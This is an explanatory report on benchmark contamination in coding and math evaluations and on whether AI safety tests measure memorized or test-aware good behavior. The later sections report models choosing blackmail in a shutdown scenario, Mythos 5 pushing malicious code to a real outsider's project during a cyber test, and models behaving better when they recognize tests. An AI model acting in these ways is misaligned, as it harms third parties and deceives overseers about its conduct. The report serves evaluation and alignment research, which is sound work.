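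Flawed tasks therefore matter more as models improve, because once the leading models solve nearly all the fair tasks, much of the difference between their scores comes from the flawed ones. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved against expectations are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. These figures don't show that memory caused the rise, since some of those successes may have been lucky guesses and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

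In one of the 31, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this option was probably added in Django 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, and a human developer who had read the notes would have had the same advantage. Angulo and colleagues would call this derivative contamination. Knowing the release notes helps a model assist Django users, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would repair unfamiliar software.

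### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The company had questioned models about this benchmark in the same way and found some memorized material, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

The gap between a model's scores on SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro doesn't measure contamination alone, because the two sets of tasks were not meant to be equally hard. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, Pro is more difficult and has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, while Verified has 500 in Python alone. Even a model that had seen neither benchmark would probably score lower on Pro. To separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty, a tester would need models known not to have seen either benchmark, or new tasks matched to the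 old ones in difficulty.

In the eight months to July, the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, almost the level that Verified had reached by February. This rise is not evidence that Verified is no longer contaminated.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, citing broken tasks rather than contamination. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and a researcher then examined more closely. They judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

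These figures are hard to reconcile with the best model's score of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks passed. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since they were the engineers' main complaint about roughly 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults, such as tests that reject correct solutions. The model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fixes, or the faults may have been less serious than the engineers thought.

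Coding benchmark scores may reflect memorization. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that in April OpenAI attached a note to its own Pro score for GPT-5.5 that "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Anthropic added a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7 on Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of the benchmark.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

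In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program normally rewards a model for correct answers. In 2025, several research teams reported a strange result from this kind of training. Shao and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, even when the rewards were random. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models.

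Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the continuation matched the rest exactly. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
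| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given only the opening of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which could lead to thousands of different questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, added "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7.

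Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no questions exactly on the two tests released after it, AIME 2025 and that version of LiveMathBench. It also did poorly on Minerva Math, a 2022 test, so a test's age alone doesn't determine whether a model has memorized it. Some endings are easy to guess, but too few to explain the result on MATH-500. Even when given 80% of each LiveMathBench question, both models completed only 5% of the questions exactly.

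This is some of the clearest evidence of exposure for any public model. It doesn't show what Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have scored on MATH-500 without that exposure. The model might have solved many of the problems anyway, and Wu and colleagues found that it outperformed Llama on new mathematics problems.

### Whether random rewards improve reasoning

When the researchers repeated the random-reward experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved on MATH-500. They had presented the problems in a chat format, which was not part of the model's original training and in which it does far worse. Reinforcement learning adapted the model to this format, and most of the gain only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the format.

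To find out whether memory explained the rest, they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic. A program combined whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into calculations of 5 or 10 steps. They used 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for testing. When correct answers were rewarded, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable, and any gains were small. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

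Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers and don't improve its reasoning. They say their arithmetic experiment rules out another explanation, that a model with strong mathematical skills benefits from almost any training. That claim is too strong, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems not only in being new to the model. The rewards also differed, since arithmetic answers could earn partial credit for being close, while MATH-500 answers were marked right or wrong. New competition problems with the same rewards as MATH-500 would have made a fairer comparison.

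Shao and colleagues had suggested instead that random rewards bring out useful habits Qwen2.5 already has, such as working through a problem in computer code. Wu and colleagues reject this explanation, replying that the model's answers to MATH-500 changed less after training with random rewards than with correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between old and new answers was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones. However, the same pattern appeared on the ten-step arithmetic problems, where the overlap was 0.25 with random rewards and 0.19 with correct ones. The model couldn't have memorized those problems, so the pattern isn't a sign of memorization.

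They also describe how random rewards could have an effect at all. The training method limits how far a token's probability can usefully move, here to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit matters. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, which could equally be a memorized answer or a reliable habit of the kind Shao and colleagues have in mind.

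This evidence does not settle the dispute over the mechanism, but a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is still a poor basis for concluding that a training method improves reasoning. Many of the methods proposed in 2025 relied on such gains. Wu and colleagues recommend testing new methods on uncontaminated problems and on more than one family of models.

### Answers found during the test

BrowseComp tests how well a model can track down obscure information on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the scores it had reported for Claude Opus 4.6 because an improved check had found answers that the model had reached through leaked material. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the numbers:

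| Setup | Newly flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3 | Counted all three as wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the problems again; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by 0.24 points, the value of three problems, which implies that the benchmark has about 1,250 problems. The 11 flagged answers were therefore about 0.9% of the total. A similar check in February had found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, and lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

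The model found the leaked answers on the web while taking the test, so they were in its context rather than memorized in its weights. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. It requires web access, but it can happen even with a model trained before the benchmark existed.

A record of the pages a model visited can show where an answer came from, but testers can't trace a memorized answer this way. They can also block a leaked page and repeat the question. Anthropic did this and found that 8 of the 11 answers didn't depend on the leaks. There is no equally simple way to remove a memorized answer from a finished model.

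A model might get a different result on a second attempt even without a leak, so the rerun is imperfect evidence. Counting the three single-agent answers as wrong was strict, since the model might have found some of them legitimately. Anthropic rechecked only the best of its single-agent results. The original check missed these cases, and the main uncertainty is how many the improved check still misses.

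### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

A German research consortium released Soofi S, an open German and English model, in July 2026. Its training data included reworded questions from 25 benchmarks. The developers meant to use only the parts of each benchmark intended for training, but soon after the release, people who examined the published data found reworded test questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, in both English and German.

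*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) confirms the mistake and explains its cause. GPQA has no training set. Its makers published all the questions as a single file, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default, and the consortium's program selected files by their labels. A wider check found the same error with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, three benchmarks on which the consortium hadn't reported scores.

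The developers tracked the model's scores during training but noticed nothing unusual. In the later stage of training that included the questions, accuracy on Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. This gain of 11.1 points did not stand out, because scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, and by 9.0 points on the science and technical subjects of MMLU. The practice collection made up only about 0.05% of the data for this stage, and the developers could not distinguish its effect from ordinary learning by looking at the curve.

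Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, might have raised suspicion. *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Soofi S originally led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. It led by only 1.1 points on MMLU's science and technical subjects and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, and was slightly behind on MMLU-Pro. ConStat is designed to detect this pattern, in which a lead on one science test nearly disappears on others. The pattern doesn't show how much the GPQA score was inflated, though, because the test has only 198 questions and a difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points. Measuring the inflation properly would require a second copy of Soofi S trained without the GPQA questions.

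The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and published a corrected set of practice questions. Its program now uses a checked list of permitted files for each benchmark, which should prevent the same mistake. The consortium will also search training data for sequences of words that match test questions. This is a weaker safeguard because matching text often misses reworded or translated duplicates like the GPQA questions.

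Project members told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the error only because the data was public. They also cite an evaluation on unpublished questions that confirmed the model's results, but Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium.

### Cursor's code in Grok 4.5

Cursor, which makes software for programming with AI, made a second disclosure that month. It had trained the model Grok 4.5 with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor before launching the model on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor says the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code. This gives the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's benchmark of programming tasks from real Cursor sessions, so Cursor left it out of the launch results.

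Cursor says the exact effect is unclear. It doesn't specify in its footnote whether the copied code contained solutions to the tasks or only the surrounding files. Solutions would let a model recall answers directly. Familiarity with the surrounding files could help less directly, because a model that already knows a project needs less time to find where to make a change.

Cursor later listed Grok 4.5 on the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, with an asterisk and the same warning. At its high setting, the model scored 66.7%, tied with Anthropic's Opus 5 High and behind only five entries. The scores are so close that even a modest advantage would matter. For example, if exposure had added five points to all of Grok 4.5's results, its best entry would have ranked 16th without them.

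Cursor has since introduced version 4.0 with new, longer tasks, and no longer lists Grok 4.5. The new version is much harder, and Opus 5 High's score fell from 66.7% to 44.7%. Running Grok 4.5 on it and comparing its drop with those of other models could give a rough estimate of its earlier advantage, provided the new tasks don't depend on the same code. Later Grok models are listed, but their scores can't be used for this estimate because the models differ from Grok 4.5 in other ways.

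Unlike the mistake in Soofi S, this one would have been very hard for outsiders to discover. They can't search Grok's training data or the code behind the benchmark, so they depend on Cursor to report such problems. Cursor reported this one at the launch, but readers can't count on such disclosures.

### Audit trails for leaderboards

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Under this rule, anyone who publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, the results of any checks for leaks, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should show a separate score for that part. The rule would also apply to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark without describing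 its contents or how it was checked.

One of Ganhotra's complaints is that OpenAI published its findings about the two SWE-bench tests but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, testers could score models separately on the flawed tasks and the rest. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a score of 80%. The first passes 10 of the 82 flawed tasks and the second passes 30. On the other 418 tasks, the first model scores 93.3% and the second 88.5%. The second model's extra passes on flawed tasks wouldn't prove that it had memorized anything, but a tester would know where to look. Neither new score could be compared with older results on all 500 tasks, because removing tasks that models tend to fail makes the test easier.

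A published list of hidden requirements may also end up in training data. Putting each requirement into the task description avoids this problem by giving every model the same information. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a computer's command line, already makes this kind of repair. For version 4.0, its maintainers corrected 19 tasks, removed tasks that the latest models always solved, and recorded the changes in a log for each task. When the first digit of the version number changes, testers have to run their models again.

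OpenAI's advice after the first audit relies more on secrecy. It recommends password-protecting published tests, strictly filtering training data for marker strings, and having experts write more benchmarks privately. Secrecy makes leaks less likely but also keeps outsiders from finding broken tasks. Both SWE-bench audits found many broken tasks in tests that had been public for some time. An outside auditor with confidential access to a private test could check its tasks without making them public. To check for contamination, the auditor would also need access to the training data, which most developers of leading models don't give to outsiders.

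## Memorized good behavior in safety tests

Most of the tests described so far measure what a model can do. Safety researchers also test what a model does when it has a chance to behave badly. In one well-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to wipe the model, and the testers watch whether it tries blackmail. The model has no single correct answer to recall, because it can decline to blackmail someone in many ways. Testers therefore can't search for a leaked answer as they can with BrowseComp, where each answer is a fixed piece of text. Changing the details of the scenario also reveals less than changing a math problem does, because the right conduct usually stays the same.

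A model that can't solve new mathematics problems will fail them, but almost any capable model can behave well in a given scenario. Whether it will also behave well elsewhere depends on why it did so. It may have trained on similar scenarios, it may have recognized that it was being tested, or it may have a disposition to behave well that carries over to other situations. The table shows what to expect if only one of these explanations applies.

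| Why the model behaves well | New scenario of the same kind | Different kind of scenario | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trained on similar scenarios | Good | Unreliable | Good only in familiar situations |
| It recognizes tests | Good if it looks like a test | Good if it looks like a test | Unreliable |
| Its disposition carries over | Good | Good | Good |

The causes can also combine. A model that has read about the blackmail scenario may recognize it as a test for that very reason.

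*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats contaminated benchmarks and misleading safety tests as related cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It doesn't claim that all such failures have the same cause.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

The best evidence about the first explanation comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in the scenario above. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting this behavior. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario. Their test combined temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

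The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. In a second version, the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. In a third dataset, the user, rather than the assistant, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gave advice.

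| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists and gives reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Although the last two rows look equally good, training on advice reduced misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, and training on similar scenarios did not. The result of training on similar scenarios resembles shallow generalization, since the improvement reached new scenarios of the same kind but not other kinds. Because the training scenarios were not copies of the test, a developer could get this result even if a search for matching text found no contamination.

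Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on advice about the same subject without this rewriting gave a misbehavior rate of 19%, barely better than with no added training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good conduct can work better than showing examples of it.

Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

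When the researchers changed the name of the AI in the research-sabotage scenario from Claude to something else, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a story and drew on how fiction portrays AI. Changing the name shouldn't affect a model that is generally disposed to behave well, so some of Sonnet 4's good behavior seems to have depended on playing the character called Claude.

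They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to behave best, although a model could have learned to recite it without following it. Since the constitution doesn't directly mention these scenarios, the improvement must involve more than recitation. Still, the trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the difference remained even in Opus 4.5.

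### How far the training carries

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey gave a more pessimistic summary on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings. Lindsey wrote that training a model to behave as its developers intend, called alignment training, often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

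This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found both narrow and broad effects. The advice experiment shows that good conduct can carry over, but not that it usually does. It also used older, mostly smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. The two versions scored about the same on realistic tests of chat and agent behavior. Training on Anthropic's documents had an effect that persisted after reinforcement learning, but the models and documents were different, so the two results don't directly conflict.

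Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that training aimed at safety tests can also improve behavior outside those tests. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery, by raising scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer audits. Using several benchmarks together may have made the agents less likely to settle on methods that worked only on those benchmarks. However, correcting a known fault is easier to check than preventing faults nobody has described.

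Good conduct in training also doesn't reveal which values a model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could then generalize to different values. A test would not distinguish them if it covered only situations where both sets of values agree.

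### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether the model might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judges the risk very low but not negligible. Its case rests partly on tests of the model's behavior, so it also has to argue that contamination and tuning to the tests didn't make those results unreliable.

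Anthropic says it knows of no test material that Opus 4.6 was trained on. Many of the scenarios are new in every run, and auditors can adapt them when the model does something surprising. The public datasets Anthropic used in the tests all contain marker strings, and it did not build close copies of them for training. It trained the model on some generated data about faults such as flattery, but not on the most serious behavior in the tests, such as sabotaging research or government decisions.

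The last point is the strongest. If the training data contained no examples of how to respond to an opportunity for sabotage, the model can't simply have learned the expected response from that data. But early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models. If those models included Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 could have picked up some of the responses Sonnet 4.5 had learned.

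The other points are weaker. A developer that knows of no contamination may still have missed some, as the rephrased AIME questions in Opus 4.5's training data showed. Marker strings don't catch articles that discuss a test without including its string. New scenarios prevent a model from recalling an old one, but Sonnet 4.5 had trained on generated scenarios, and testing it on new ones of the same kind would have made it look safe. The tests therefore also need to cover kinds of situations the model hasn't trained on.

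Anthropic also tried its audits on models with planted faults. An automated auditor found 7 of 10 odd behaviors that researchers had written into a model's instructions, and rated four models trained to be subtly misaligned as worse than their ordinary counterparts. In an earlier exercise, human investigators found the fault in a model that researchers had trained to hide it. These exercises are a useful counterpart to deliberately contaminating a model, but they used weaker models than Opus 4.6. A closer check on memorized good behavior would be to train a model to behave well only in situations that resemble the audits and see whether the auditor detects this.

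Anthropic's argument makes it unlikely that Opus 4.6 passed mainly by memorizing scenarios, but it doesn't measure how much familiarity with similar material helped. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule out bad behavior in situations it hasn't tested, and assumes in the rest of its analysis that rare cases may exist.

### Scenarios generated for each audit

Petri is an open-source tool that uses language models to simulate a whole scenario from a short description of a situation, such as an assistant finding evidence of fraud while sorting invoices. An auditor model plays the people involved and invents the results of the tested model's tool use, such as the contents of a file it opens. The auditor can react to what the tested model does, so two runs from the same description can develop differently. Another model then reads the transcript and classifies the behavior. Bloom, another tool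 from Anthropic, starts from a description of one behavior and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs.

Testing a model on new scenarios can change whether it appears safe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, models trained on scenarios similar to those in the original test looked safe on that test but not in wider audits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) generated a much larger set of scenarios in an investigation that began with a real incident.

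In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. The model was supposed to break into a simulated network. Instead, it tried to slip malicious code into the software project of a real person unconnected to the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

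To see whether this was an isolated case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) used Petri to generate 100 scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a permitted target, a record of failed attempts, and an opportunity to attack an outsider instead. Nothing in the scenarios could affect the real internet. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

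| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
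| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack seemed impractical, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of context before the end, so its measured rate may be too low. Opus 5.5 scored zero, but its true rate in scenarios like these could be as high as about 1%, or 3% if the three runs of each scenario count as one.

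### Replaying the incident with different details

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident in a simulation. They started from a summary of Mythos 5's work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating, for example, that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. If the model had attacked because it misunderstood the situation, this information should have stopped it.

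With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (95% confidence interval about 4% to 30%).

In separate runs, the researchers stopped the task and asked Mythos 5 about the situation. With about four additions, it already said more often than not that the attack was outside the rules and would harm a real person. It would have done well on a safety test made up of such questions. The researchers suggest that its alignment training may generalize better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the training details they needed to check this.

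Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

GPT-5.5 was among the six, although it never delivered malicious code in the generated scenarios. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the replay began with an attack already under way and counted preparations as continuing it. But they show how much a verdict can depend on where a scenario starts and what the testers count.

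### Recognizing a test

A model may also behave differently in two scenarios because one looks more artificial than the other. For example, an invented company's email may contain an implausibly convenient secret, or a simulated website may return inconsistent results. If a model behaves well in a published scenario and badly in a new one, it may have learned the published one, or the new one may look more real. If it behaves well in both, it may have recognized both as tests.

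Kutasov and colleagues link Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate to training on similar scenarios. A speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* instead says the model got excellent results in Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognized when it was being tested. Both explanations could be true, since training on many artificial dilemmas might also teach a model to recognize them.

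A model that suspects a test of its conduct has a reason to behave more carefully, but one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it decides that an attack can't hurt anyone. Mythos 5 often gave this second justification in the incident and the replays, on poor evidence. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not a person, although many human programmers have such files.

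In the generated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. This makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the replays for the same reason. The model might be more careful with real targets, though its attacks broke the rules of the task even in a simulation.

In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 consider that it might be in a test of its alignment. Later Claude models attacked much less, but they raised this possibility far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the later models are better aligned or better at recognizing such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explains the improvement.

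Counting how often a model mentions a test is an imperfect check of whether it suspects one. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as a test of alignment 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the idea, but the model may also have suspected a test without writing that down. Lindsey warns that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

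Testers can try to make it harder for a model to recognize a test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the instructions and tools from its real coding product, based some scenarios on real work inside the company, and filtered out unrealistic messages from the auditor. It also reran most of its important tests while suppressing the model's internal signals associated with being in a test. If a model behaves much worse with those signals suppressed, recognition was probably helping it pass. If its behavior doesn't change, that is some evidence that recognition wasn't helping, provided the researchers found the right signals. Anthropic still describes many of its tests as recognizably unrealistic and calls recognition the biggest challenge for its assessments.

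Observing real use avoids artificial scenarios, but serious temptations are rare there, and a model can mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, in 0.76% of its work inside the company, a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation. They therefore advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.
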